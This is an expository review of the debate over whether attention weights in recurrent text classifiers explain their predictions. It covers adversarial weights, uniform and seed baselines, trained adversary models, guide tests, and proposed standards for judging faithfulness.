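A shuffle shows what typically happens when the weights change. To find the extreme case, Jain and Wallace search for what they call adversarial attention, meaning weights that differ as much as possible from the model's own while leaving the prediction nearly unchanged. For each text, they look for k such sets of weights, α⁽¹⁾ to α⁽ᵏ⁾:

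- maximise Σᵢ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α) + 1/(k(k − 1)) · Σ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾), where the second sum runs over all pairs i < j
- subject to TVD(ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾, ŷ) ≤ ε for every i

The first sum measures how far the new weights are from the model's own weights α. The second measures how far they are from one another, so that the search returns varied alternatives. The constraint keeps each new prediction ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾ within a tolerance ε of the original prediction ŷ. Jain and Wallace set ε to 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, which has more possible outputs, so small changes in each can add up to a large TVD.

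In practice, they replace the constraint with a penalty of 500 times the amount by which the TVD exceeds ε, averaged over the k sets, and run a standard gradient-based optimiser. They then discard any set still outside the tolerance and record the largest JSD among the rest. An optimiser can miss the best solution, so this figure is a lower bound on how far the weights could have moved.

The maximum possible JSD is about 0.69, and the search got close to it for a significant number of texts. Jain and Wallace thought very different weights might be harder to find when the model had put most of its attention on one word. They saw only a weak tendency in this direction, and every dataset had texts with both a high maximum weight and very different alternative weights.

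In the film review, the alternative weights highlight *was* instead of *waste*. In an appendix with one more example from each of eight datasets, the prediction changes by 0.001 to 0.006. One of these examples is the question "Where is Sandra?" about a text in which John and then Sandra travel to the garden. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that in the question-answering examples, the adversarial weights select another occurrence of the correct word. Unsurprisingly, a model still answers *garden* after its attention moves from one *garden* to the other. But JSD treats positions as unrelated labels, so it counts such a move as a complete change of explanation.

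Diabetes was again the exception. The search found only small departures from the original weights for positive cases, but large ones for negative cases. Jain and Wallace again attribute this to the few words that reliably indicate the positive class, and suspect that the predicted probability drops considerably when the model does not attend to them. They think this behaviour makes intuitive sense but is not typical.

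### Why such weights exist

Some simple algebra explains much of this. The final layer takes the dot product of θ with the weighted sum, so each position t has its own output score zₜ = θ · hₜ, and the total is

z = Σₜ αₜ zₜ

The model's prediction is σ(z), and σ(zₜ) is what it would predict with all the attention on position t.

Suppose a text has T words and we want other weights that give exactly the same z. The new weights must add up to 1 and satisfy Σₜ αₜ zₜ = z. These two equations in T unknowns leave T − 2 dimensions of freedom. Requiring nonnegative weights doesn't reduce this number, because softmax makes every original weight positive, so each one can move a little in either direction. The average IMDB review has 179 words, so a review of that length has a 177-dimensional family of weights that give exactly the same prediction.

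Wiegreffe and Pinter make the same point less formally. They observe that a binary classifier reduces 179 numbers to one, and that Jain and Wallace choose new weights separately for each text, so it is "no surprise" that they find what they are looking for. A task with C classes leaves T − C dimensions, which is still 11 for the average 14-word sentence in the three-class SNLI task. (The problem also exists in transformers, where *On explaining with attention matrices* (2024) proposes a projection of the weights meant to make them uniquely determined again.)

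The existence of other weights therefore reveals almost nothing about a particular model. The informative question is how far from the original weights one can move. Here are two invented three-word texts with the same attention weights, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), but different output scores:

| | Similar output scores | Very different output scores |
|---|---|---|
| Output scores zₜ | 3, 2.5, 2.7 | 4, −1, 1 |
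| Total z | 2.87 | 2.70 |
| Probability of the positive class | 0.946 | 0.937 |
| Median change over the six possible orders of the weights | 0.008 | 0.18 |
| Change with all the weight on the third word | 0.009 | 0.21 |
| Most different weights within the tolerance of 0.01 | (0, 0, 1) | (0.51, 0, 0.49) |
| JSD from the original weights | 0.53 | 0.15 |

In the first text, moving all the attention to the word that had the least lowers the probability only from 0.946 to 0.937. The resulting JSD of 0.53 is the largest possible for original weights of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). In the second text, the total falls quickly as weight leaves the first word. To keep the probability within 0.01 of the original, the total has to stay above about 2.54. The first word must then keep a weight of at least 0.51, even if the rest goes to the third word, which keeps the total higher than the second word would.

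Both texts have the same one-dimensional family of weights that leave the prediction exactly unchanged, a line from (0.74, 0.26, 0) to (0.57, 0, 0.43), so counting dimensions cannot distinguish them. Each output score in the second text is 10 times the corresponding score in the first, minus 26, so the same changes in weights cancel out in both. On this line, the JSD is never more than 0.13. The large JSD for the first text comes from the tolerance, because its output scores are so similar that any weights give a probability between 0.924 and 0.953.

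A tolerance of 0.01 also allows large changes in the total when the model is confident, because σ is nearly flat close to 0 and 1. The film review had a predicted probability of 0.01, so the search could use any weights that gave a probability up to 0.02, including all weights that made the model more certain that the review was negative. For another review, with the words "brilliant and moving performances", Wiegreffe and Pinter report predictions above 0.998 with both the original and the adversarial weights. At a probability of 0.998 the total is about 6.2, and it can fall to 4.4 before the probability changes by 0.01.

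Text length matters too. At least one word in a 179-word review must have a weight of 1/179 or less, and moving all the attention to that word gives a JSD of at least 0.67. In any long text, the JSD can therefore get close to its maximum of 0.69 if that word's output score is suitable, but it can't in the three-word examples.

For a model with a single output score, the weights that differ most from the original ones within the tolerance always put all the attention on one or two words. JSD is convex, so its maximum lies at a corner of the permitted region, where at most two words have any weight. This fits Wiegreffe and Pinter's remark that, in the review above, Jain and Wallace's method moved all the attention to one ad hoc word. Such lopsided weights result from the search method and do not show that there was a second, hidden reason for the model's answer.

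### Encoders that spread information across words

Output scores are likely to be similar when the encoder has carried the same evidence to many positions, as in the heavily mixed version of *what a waste*. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) measured how similar the hidden states of ordinary LSTMs are, using conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the hidden states in the text. Conicity is 1 if all the hidden states point in the same direction.

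Across 14 tasks, average conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for random directions in the same space. For IMDB, the figures were 0.69 and 0.08.

To get the more varied hidden states used in their erasure test, Mohankumar and colleagues added a penalty on conicity during training. On IMDB, conicity fell from 0.69 to 0.08 while accuracy fell from 89.5% to 88.5%, but on CNN question answering accuracy fell from 63% to 58%. When they repeated the shuffling test, the new models' predictions changed substantially, whereas those of the ordinary LSTMs hardly changed on several datasets. This is better evidence that high conicity makes predictions stable than a correlation between the two would be, because they lowered conicity and the predictions became less stable.

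The hidden states also seem to have affected which words got attention. On Yelp reviews, the ordinary LSTM put 28.6% of its attention on punctuation, which makes up 11.0% of the text. With the conicity penalty, the share on punctuation fell to 3.1%. Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that the hidden states may summarise the whole context instead of representing their own words. That would explain a heavily weighted full stop, but a heatmap that highlights the full stop would be useless.

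Conicity is only a rough guide, though. It takes into account all directions and ignores the length of the vectors, but a prediction depends only on θ · hₜ, so hidden states with high conicity can still differ a lot along θ. Diabetes had a conicity of 0.61, higher than Yelp or Amazon reviews, yet its positive cases were the ones where Jain and Wallace had trouble finding alternative weights. (They used bidirectional LSTMs, so the models are not quite the same.)

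Positive diabetes cases probably resemble the second invented text, in which only one word has a high output score. A summary that doesn't mention the disease would have low output scores throughout, so the attention could go almost anywhere without changing the prediction. This would explain why different attention weights gave the same prediction in the negative cases.

### From other weights to "attention is not explanation"

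It takes four premises to get from these experiments to the title of Jain and Wallace's paper:

1. An explanation has to be faithful, so a heatmap explains a prediction only if the highlighted words were responsible for it.
2. A faithful explanation is exclusive. If a very different explanation fits the same prediction equally well, neither can be taken as the reason for it.
3. For many texts, very different weights give practically the same prediction when the rest of the model stays as it is.
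4. The weights that Jain and Wallace insert are as good a candidate for the explanation as the weights the model computed.

The experiments directly support only the third premise, and they support it for many texts rather than all. The first premise is a choice about what to study. In their joint talk *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) reviewed the blog posts in which the two sides had answered each other. According to their slides, Jain's reply had admitted that the original paper assumed faithfulness was necessary for any explanation without making this clear enough. Wiegreffe and Pinter's two conceptual objections target the fourth and second premises.

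### The objection that a model computes its weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter dispute the fourth premise, arguing that an attention distribution "is not a primitive". Training adjusts the attention parameters together with the encoder and the final layer, and those parameters produce one set of weights from a text's hidden states. To produce the alternative weights, the model would need either different attention parameters, which would generally change its weights on other texts too, or different hidden states, which would also affect the prediction directly. Jain and Wallace find new weights for each text separately and do not show that any one model would produce them all.

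This is a good objection to treating the two heatmaps as equals, because the model computed the weights that highlight *waste*, while Jain and Wallace substituted the ones that highlight *was*. They acknowledge part of the problem, noting that the adversarial weights may be unlikely under the trained attention parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter later looked for different weights by training a whole model to produce them.

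Despite this objection, the experiments still show that the prediction depends little on the weights in many texts. If the model called a review negative because it attended to *waste*, we would expect attention to other words to change the prediction, or at least make it less confident. The only way to check is to change the weights while keeping everything else the same. For this test, it doesn't matter that the model would never have produced the new weights on its own, although very unusual weights can give the final layer inputs unlike any in training.

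In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) apply the interventionist account of causal explanation, from the philosophy of science, to the experiments. In this account, a cause is something whose manipulation would change the effect. The intervention has to be surgical, meaning, roughly, that it changes only the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through it. They conclude that attention layers over text cannot provide causal explanations, because surgical intervention on them fails and only non-causal kinds of explanation are left. So the close connection between the weights and the rest of the model, which Wiegreffe and Pinter cite in defence of attention, can also count against using it for causal explanations.

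Their conclusion seems too strong if the question is about hidden states. The shuffling test keeps the hidden states and θ fixed, so the weights can affect the output only through the weighted sum, which makes the intervention about as targeted as it can be. The test therefore measures how much it mattered which hidden states got the weight, but it cannot measure how much each word mattered, because the encoder has already mixed information from different words into each hidden state.

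According to Jain and Wiegreffe's summary, Jain agreed that the whole attention model is the proper unit, and then asked why people show heatmaps for a handful of examples. The question seems fair, because if the weights only make sense together with the parameters around them, a heatmap leaves out what a reader needs to interpret it.

### The objection that an explanation need not be the only one

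Wiegreffe and Pinter's other objection is to the premise of exclusivity. They argue that attention provides *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, so finding another does not show that the first is false. Jain and Wallace had partly anticipated this objection. They say that their search may be uncovering alternative but plausible explanations, in which case attention would give sufficient but not exhaustive reasons. For example, a review might contain two scathing sentences, either of which is enough to make it negative, and a heatmap that highlights only one of them would be incomplete but true. Jain and Wallace would want the model to highlight both, but they accept that others may find a sufficient explanation reasonable.

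Whether this objection succeeds depends on why the other weights give the same prediction. A model can rely on one scathing sentence even if the other would have been enough, and changing the weights so that it relies on the second does not show that it did not originally rely on the first.

The film review is probably a different case, because *was*, unlike *waste*, is not a reason to call a review negative. More likely, the hidden state at *was* carries evidence from other parts of the review, although Jain and Wallace did not trace its source. If so, the hidden state at *waste* may too. The weights show which of several similar hidden states contributed most to the sum, but not which words the evidence came from, so neither heatmap would reliably show which words explain the prediction.

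Jain answered the second objection similarly. Jain and Wiegreffe report that he agreed there can be several valid causes, but asked whether attention shows which one the model used. For hidden states, one can find out by multiplying each state's weight by its output score. In the first invented text, the first position contributes 2.1 of the total 2.87. But the heatmap shows only the weights, and no such simple multiplication works for words after an LSTM has mixed them.

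Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the exclusivity requirement for some purposes. If an explanation only has to be a plausible rationale, they say, the requirement does not apply, and people would have to judge the heatmaps, which Jain and Wallace did not ask anyone to do. But if the aim is to understand how the model gets from inputs to outputs, they call the requirement "well-defined". They add that if a model can produce several diverse sets of weights for the same prediction, attention analysis does not reveal how it uses its inputs. On faithful explanation, then, the two papers mostly disagree about whether Jain and Wallace had shown that a model can do this. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability face a related question when several circuits fit one behaviour.

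### How much of the argument survives

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that they tested only recurrent networks, certain tasks and a few attention variants. They also say that their experiments with changed weights show only that other heatmaps can give the same prediction. They infer from this that one cannot conclude that the model made a prediction *because* it attended to the inputs in a specific way.

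That inference is much more modest than "attention is not explanation", and it holds despite both objections. It doesn't depend on adversarial weights or exclusivity. The two invented texts have the same attention weights, but in one the prediction would be nearly the same with any weights, while in the other it depends on the first word keeping more than half of the weight. Their heatmaps would look identical, so a reader could not use them to tell which text was which.

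These results do not show that attention weights never explain predictions. The positive diabetes cases show that a trained BiLSTM can depend heavily on where its attention goes, and that the search can fail even on long texts. Jain and Wallace suggest that their search could measure how reliable the weights are for a given text. That seems a better use for it than judging attention in general, although the tolerance would have to take the model's confidence into account. For a classifier like theirs, another check needs less computation. The output scores take one dot product per word, and the smallest and largest scores give the full range of predictions that any attention weights could produce for that text.

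## The controls added by the rebuttal

Jain and Wallace showed that many predictions hardly change when the attention weights change a lot, but they had no baseline. Wiegreffe and Pinter added four controls. They gave every word the same weight, retrained the classifier from different random starting values, trained a complete second classifier to attend to different words, and passed the attention weights to a simpler model that sees each word on its own. In their conference talk, they connect the experiments to three requirements for attention to be a faithful explanation. It should be necessary for good performance, hard to manipulate, and useful to a model without context.

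They kept Jain and Wallace's bidirectional LSTM with additive scoring, and their two-class tasks except the one about drug reactions, because some of those tweets were no longer available. They scored each model by its F1 on the positive class:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of positive texts the model calls positive, FP the number of negative texts it calls positive, and FN the number of positive texts it calls negative. A perfect classifier scores 1. One that calls every text positive scores about 0.67 on IMDb and SST, where half the test texts are positive, and about 0.33 on Diabetes, where a fifth are.

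### Uniform weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether a task needs attention at all by fixing every weight at 1/T for a text of T words and training the rest of the model as usual. They argue that if this model does as well as the ordinary one, there is no point in using the ordinary model's weights for any kind of explanation.

In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) trained a slightly larger classifier normally and only then replaced its attention weights with uniform ones, so the encoder could not adapt to them. The last column of the table gives their results for additive scoring.

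| Dataset | F1, learned weights | F1, trained with uniform weights | Fall | Fall when uniform weights replace learned ones after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 | F1 drops to 0 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 | 0.216 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 | 0.100 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 | 0.098 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 | 0.023 |

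Wiegreffe and Pinter leave the two news datasets out of their later experiments because they conclude that these are not useful test cases: "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The fall on 20 Newsgroups is about three texts in a test set of 334. But the fall on SST is almost the same size, and they keep SST as a borderline case. They later defend keeping it by pointing out that attention on SST varies little between training runs, which is a different property from being necessary.

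The last column complicates the exclusion of 20 Newsgroups. A classifier can do this task without attention, but the one Tutek and Šnajder trained with attention lost about 0.1 of F1 without it, or 0.35 when it used scaled dot-product scoring. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues saw the same pattern in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019), where changing the weights only after training hurt performance more than also changing them during training. Wiegreffe and Pinter's control therefore shows whether the task needs attention, but finding out whether a particular model uses it requires changing the weights after training.

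AG News fails both versions. Tutek and Šnajder calculated the probability their classifier would give the predicted class with all the attention on a single word, and averaged it over the words of correctly classified texts. The average was 0.887 on AG News, so almost any word's hidden state was enough for the prediction. On Anemia it was 0.568. In preliminary experiments, they also found that models with more LSTM layers depended less on their attention. On IMDb, uniform weights lowered F1 by 0.100 with one layer, 0.031 with two and 0.012 with three.

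So Jain and Wallace's results on AG News provide little evidence about classifiers that depend on attention. They are still a reason to read heatmaps with caution, because an AG News heatmap looks as informative as any other.

The control might also distinguish whole types of task. Vashishth and colleagues argue that when a task has only one input text, attention reduces to a gate, a component that scales each hidden state up or down, and its weights then do not reflect the model's reasoning. The argument doesn't apply to translation or to tasks with a second text, where the weights also depend on something outside the text being attended to. According to Neely and Schouten, the same paper's experiments found that models for those tasks rely more heavily on attention. A gate's weights can still be informative, since what it lets through can matter a great deal. But the argument does suggest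 that both sides of the dispute ran most of their experiments on the kind of task where attention matters least.

### Retraining with different random seeds

A number called the random seed determines a model's starting parameter values, so training runs with different seeds produce different models even on the same data. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models with different seeds. For each test text, they calculated the JSD between each model's attention weights and those of the original model, which they call the base model. They plotted the results in the same way as Jain and Wallace's adversarial results, to show how much divergence to expect by chance.

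The attention weights were surprisingly similar across random seeds on SST, but on Diabetes they varied a great deal for the negative texts. Jain and Wallace's search had found very different weights for those same texts, which Wiegreffe and Pinter consider less impressive because retraining with a different seed also changes the weights a lot.

But the two kinds of divergence measure different things, because Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights, whereas a new seed also changes the hidden states. Two models can reach the same answer in different ways, and each heatmap can be right about its own model, so variation between seeds isn't evidence that any of the heatmaps is unfaithful. It also doesn't weaken Jain and Wallace's finding that the base model's predictions on negative Diabetes texts barely depended on where the attention went. Variation between seeds is a better baseline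 for other retrained models, such as the adversary that Wiegreffe and Pinter train next.

Seed variation matters more to someone using a heatmap to learn about the task, for example which phrases in a discharge summary indicate diabetes. If a second training run would highlight other phrases, one model's heatmap is not enough. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) also found unstable attention in convolutional and LSTM classifiers, especially on the Diabetes dataset. To address this, it averaged parameter values from different points in training, which made the convolutional models' attention weights more stable.

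The result for SST is less secure. *SEAT* (2022), which proposes a more stable form of attention, repeated the seed comparison with a recurrent network and found heavy tails on SST, meaning that a noticeable number of sentences had very different weights under another seed. *SEAT* interprets this as instability in ordinary attention. Both findings could be true if the weights agree for most sentences and differ sharply for a minority, but then a user could not tell which kind of sentence a given heatmap belongs to.

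### A second model trained to attend elsewhere

Jain and Wallace's alternative weights did not come from any one model. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary is a complete model with the same design as the base model, but with its own encoder, attention parameters and final layer. Write ŷ and α for the base model's prediction and weights, and ŷ′ and α′ for the adversary's. Training minimises this loss, summed over the training texts:

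loss = TVD(ŷ′, ŷ) − λ · KL[α′ ‖ α]

The first term penalises the adversary for predictions that differ from the base model's, and the second rewards it for attention weights that differ. The setting λ determines how much change in the prediction is worth accepting for a given change in attention. In *what a waste*, swapping the weights of *what* and *waste* gives a KL of 1.42. With λ = 0.01, the reward for the swap is 0.014, which exceeds the penalty when the hidden states are heavily mixed (a TVD of 0.003) but not when they are mixed much less (0.21). The adversary can also change its hidden states.

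Each adversary has to use one set of parameters for every text, which removes most of the freedom that Jain and Wallace's search had. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversaries with 10 to 16 values of λ per dataset. They plotted each adversary's average TVD from the base model on the test texts against its average JSD.

If the attention can move a long way before the predictions change, the resulting curve is convex, staying low and climbing only towards the end. A convex curve supports Jain and Wallace. If small changes in attention already change the predictions a lot, the curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. This concave shape supports using attention as a faithful explanation.

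Most of the curves were convex. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that this lends support to the claim that attention weights are "easily manipulable", though they call the effect in Jain and Wallace's results "a considerable exaggeration". The table shows some of their adversaries, with F1, TVD and JSD in that order in each cell.

| Dataset (F1 of base model) | Only copies predictions (λ = 0) | Best imitator with JSD above 0.4 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 |
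|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (0.775) | 0.779, 0.012, 0.098 | 0.775, 0.015, 0.409 | 0.690, 0.051, 0.646 | 0.643, 0.069, 0.693 |
| Anemia (0.938) | 0.936, 0.008, 0.056 | 0.942, 0.017, 0.481 | 0.938, 0.030, 0.576 | 0.872, 0.086, 0.693 |
| SST (0.831) | 0.816, 0.032, 0.075 | 0.823, 0.036, 0.514 | 0.815, 0.038, 0.623 | 0.821, 0.036, 0.624 |
| IMDb (0.902) | 0.906, 0.011, 0.043 | 0.906, 0.014, 0.405 | 0.905, 0.022, 0.615 | 0.885, 0.039, 0.691 |

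On IMDb, the adversary's attention can move most of the way to the maximum divergence with no loss of F1. Even at a JSD of 0.691, where the two models' weights hardly overlap, F1 is only 0.017 lower than the base model's. On SST, changing the attention has almost no effect on the predictions, and uniform weights do better than the adversaries at combining a high JSD with a low TVD. On Diabetes and Anemia, the predictions change little up to a JSD of about 0.4 and then get worse. In the breakdown by class, the only nearly concave curve is for the positive Diabetes texts, where Jain and Wallace had found only small departures from the original attention.

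Jain and Wallace's results, plotted on the same axes, lie well below the curves, which is the evidence that those results are exaggerated. In the review with "brilliant and moving performances", their search put all the attention on one word, while the trained adversary kept weights above 0.1 on several.

Some of the gap comes from retraining, though. Even the adversaries trained with λ = 0, which were not rewarded for attending differently, had an average TVD of 0.008 to 0.032 from the base model's predictions. Jain and Wallace allowed a TVD of only 0.01 on these tasks, and their search started from the base model's own hidden states. A retrained model would probably have exceeded their tolerance on three of the four datasets, whatever its attention weights. On SST, retraining accounts for nearly all of the TVD.

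### How firm the adversary's numbers are

The best imitators in the table come from the main results of Wiegreffe and Pinter, who picked the adversary with the highest F1 among those with an average JSD above 0.4. On IMDb, this rule selects a model with an F1 of 0.906 and a JSD of 0.405 over one with an F1 of 0.905 and a JSD of 0.615. The main results therefore understate how far attention can move, and the full list in their appendix is more favourable to Jain and Wallace.

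They also made this selection on the test set, where they did all their analysis, as Jain and Wallace had. On SST they used the test loss to choose the best training epoch. Researchers normally choose settings on separate data, because the best of many scores is partly luck. Luck probably explains why the best Anemia adversary scores slightly higher than the model it imitates. Selecting on the test set matters little for the main conclusion, since neighbouring settings have a similar F1.

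Random variation between runs is a bigger problem. On SST, raising λ from 0.00052 to 0.000525 increased the JSD from 0.150 to 0.514, and on IMDb a higher λ sometimes gave a lower JSD. The paper lists only one result per setting, so the points on the curves are uncertain.

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, reran the adversary on these four datasets with the same λ as the best imitators. Their models also kept their accuracy, but the JSD was 0.316 instead of 0.514 on SST and 0.384 instead of 0.481 on Anemia. On IMDb and Diabetes it was somewhat higher than before. The general result holds up, but the exact figures differ. On AG News, which they also tested, the JSD reached 0.664 with a TVD of only 0.009, as one would expect for a task that doesn't need attention.

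Wen and colleagues tried to extend the test to question answering and natural language inference, but training failed to produce different attention weights there. Attention may be harder to manipulate in tasks with two texts, which fits the evidence that models rely on it more in such tasks. Or the training procedure may have needed other settings, a possibility they did not pursue.

Neely and Schouten suggest a way to connect the adversary with the uniform baseline. One could plot how good the best adversary is against how much performance falls when attention is disabled, instead of sorting datasets into those that need attention and those that don't. If attention that matters more is harder to replace, the best adversaries should get worse as the fall gets larger. Wiegreffe and Pinter's figures fit this, though four datasets are limited evidence. The loss of F1 at λ = 0.01 is 0.132 on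 Diabetes, 0.066 on Anemia, 0.017 on IMDb and 0.010 on SST, and ranking the datasets by the fall with uniform weights gives the same order.

### What a different model can reveal about the original

No model had produced Jain and Wallace's alternative weights. The adversary fixes this problem, but it has its own hidden states, so its weights might accurately describe how it works without casting any doubt on the base model's weights.

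Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, ran both kinds of adversary on IMDb, SST and 20 Newsgroups. Accuracy dropped a lot when they kept the base model's parameters and pushed only the attention away from the original, but not when they trained a new model to attend differently. They infer that the new model probably redistributes information across its hidden states, so that the positions it attends to contain the evidence.

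Wen and colleagues provide some support for this. They grouped the hidden states by attention rank (all the highest-weighted ones together, then all the second-highest, and so on) and estimated each group's mutual information with the model's output, a measure of how much knowing one reveals about the other. In the ordinary BiLSTM with additive attention, the rankings by attention and by mutual information agreed closely, with an average weighted Kendall's τ of 0.92. In the adversaries, τ was only 0.02 to 0.09 lower. The adversaries thus attended to different positions from the base model, but the hidden states they attended to were still the informative ones.

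It is less clear how this comes about. When Wen and colleagues fixed the attention weights in advance and trained only the encoder and final layer, the correlation fell on every dataset, drastically on most. The encoder evidently doesn't move information to the positions with high weights. When they fixed the hidden states and retrained the attention, the correlation stayed as high as before. So it may arise mainly because the attention layer learns to put weight on informative states, and there are many of these when the encoder spreads evidence widely. Their measure is limited because it averages over texts and because a hidden state can contain information that the final layer ignores. They also acknowledge that it does not connect the weights to the input words.

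A successful adversary shows that the data, the model design and the predictions do not determine a model's attention weights, but it does not show that the base model's attention heatmap misrepresents the base model.

Tutek and Šnajder make two further objections. First, an adversary that copies the base model's predictions also copies its mistakes, which may push it towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar attention. This objection is the less convincing one, because the test is meant to find different attention for the *same* predictions. Second, without knowing which words are good reasons for a prediction, one cannot tell whether a high JSD means a misleading explanation or another acceptable one. This objection is stronger, since JSD treats a shift of attention from *dull* to *boring* the same as a shift from *dull* to a comma.

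They ran the test anyway, and its results changed sensibly when the model changed. They trained some classifiers to guess masked words as well as classify texts, which forces each hidden state to keep more information about its own word. Except in one case on Diabetes, adversaries of these classifiers had to change the predictions more to reach the same JSD.

The same kind of experiment has led people to different conclusions. Neely and Schouten point to *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), in which Pruthi and colleagues also trained models to shift their attention. Pruthi and colleagues stress how easy the weights are to manipulate, and Tutek and Šnajder infer that someone could train a biased model to hide what it relies on. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead conclude, mainly from their remaining experiment, that trained attention captures something meaningful that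 an adversary cannot easily "hack".

### Attention weights as guides for a simpler model

In this experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter use the weights from one model to guide another:

1. Train the LSTM classifier and record its attention weights for every text.
2. Build a simpler model, which they call a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), with a non-mixing encoder like Jain and Wallace's.
3. Train and test the MLP with the recorded weights in its weighted sum, so that it has to use them as they are.

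If the MLP does well, the weights must point to words that are useful for the task. For comparison, they also train the MLP with uniform weights, with attention weights that it learns itself, and with weights from the adversary with λ = 0.001. These are the F1 scores:

| Weights used by the MLP | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the MLP | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
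| From the base LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The MLP scored higher with the LSTM's weights than with its own on all four datasets, though by only 0.007 on SST. With the LSTM's weights, the MLP also outperformed the LSTM with uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer from this that attention matters more on these tasks than the type of encoder. The adversary's weights were much worse than the LSTM's on three datasets and equally good on Anemia. On SST and IMDb, they were even worse than uniform weights, and the MLP using them scored about as well as, or worse than, a classifier that labels every text positive.

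Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the exception to the Anemia data. Most of the examples are positive, and a few words strongly indicate the class, so the adversary had trouble moving away from those words and its weights stayed closer to the base model's. Its JSD was about 0.58, compared with more than 0.61 on the other datasets. That difference is small, so it may not be the whole explanation. Another possible reason is that the MLP does fairly well on Anemia whatever weights it gets, as its F1 of 0.873 with uniform weights suggests.

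Wiegreffe and Pinter used an adversary with λ = 0.001 throughout this comparison, although the best imitators of the base model had λ between 0.0002 and 0.0008 and attention closer to the base model's. On Diabetes, the adversary's F1 on its own task had already fallen to 0.690, so it was not an equal alternative to the base model, and its poor performance as a guide for the MLP proves little. This objection is much weaker for SST and IMDb. The IMDb adversary classified reviews as well as the base model (F1 of 0.905), but its weights lowered the MLP's F1 to 0.700.

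### Informative words and faithful explanations

The guide test is good evidence that trained attention weights are not arbitrary. It is more doubtful evidence of faithfulness, because it checks whether the highlighted words individually help another model predict the class, not whether the LSTM relied on them. A list of words that correlate with good reviews, compiled without any neural network, could also produce useful guide weights. Similarly, the physician in Mullenbach and colleagues' study had approved of snippets picked by a method that did not use the model.

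A faithful heatmap can also fail the test. Suppose an LSTM encodes the evidence from a whole review in its hidden state at the final full stop and puts most of its attention there. The weight would correctly identify the hidden state that the final layer used, but an MLP given only the full stop would learn nothing from it.

The adversaries probably put much of their attention on uninformative words. The KL term in their loss gives the largest reward for putting weight on words that the base model almost ignored, and these tend to carry little information by themselves. The adversary could still classify the texts because the hidden states at those positions contain information from elsewhere in the text, whereas the MLP sees only the words. A bad score therefore shows that the adversary's heatmap points to uninformative words, but the adversary may still have used the hidden states at those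 positions.

This does matter when comparing the two heatmaps. If both LSTMs rely on the same informative words, the base model's heatmap is the better account of the input, because it highlights those words and the adversary's does not. But one would have to show separately that the LSTMs rely on those words, for example by deleting the words from the input.

The MLP may still have indirect access to context. Its word vectors carry none, but the LSTM computed the attention weights it uses after reading the whole text. If a negative review contains both *brilliant* and *dull*, and the LSTM's hidden states already encode the negative sentiment, the attention layer may put most of its weight on *dull*. The MLP will then classify the review correctly because the weights carry that information. This could partly explain why the MLP performs better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it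 learns itself.

Jain and Wallace's question was about the model, but Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves describe the test as measuring how useful the weights are independently of the model. They say that the weights encode a kind of model-independent word importance.

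## Standards for judging explanations after the dispute

Wiegreffe and Pinter's guide test scored a simpler model against human-assigned labels for the texts. By the standards Jacovi and Goldberg proposed in April 2020, such a test cannot show that an explanation is faithful. In their paper, an opinion piece without experiments, they complain that researchers often tested explanations without naming the property they were testing, and they suggest how to do better.

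### Five guidelines

Jacovi and Goldberg make five recommendations:

1. State whether you are evaluating plausibility or faithfulness, and use methods that suit it.
2. Do not ask people to judge the quality of an explanation if the question is faithfulness. Someone who could tell whether it is faithful would already understand the model and not need it.
3. Do not use human labels either. Wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones, and labels bring in people's ideas of what the model should have done.
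4. Do not trust a claim that a model is inherently interpretable. Test its explanations like any others.
5. Do not infer faithfulness from how well people do a task with the help of the explanations.

As tests of faithfulness, the physician's ratings of Mullenbach and colleagues' snippets break the second guideline, and the guide test breaks the third. Jacovi and Goldberg use attention as their example for the fourth, because some researchers had considered it inherently interpretable before the 2019 papers cast doubt on it.

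"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues in its fifth guideline that better user performance is not evidence that a system's explanations are faithful. It describes an invented system whose heatmaps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users trust the better-looking heatmaps and make better decisions, although no heatmap shows what the model relied on. The paper also warns of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes that explanation for the model's reasoning.

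### The assumptions behind the tests

To check an explanation against a model's reasoning, one has to know what counts as reasoning and when two cases of it are the same. The field had no agreed definition, so papers devised their own tests. Jacovi and Goldberg trace these tests back to three assumptions:

- **Model assumption.** Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It follows that a method is unfaithful if it explains two such models differently, and that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's.
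- **Prediction assumption.** On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. It follows that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs.
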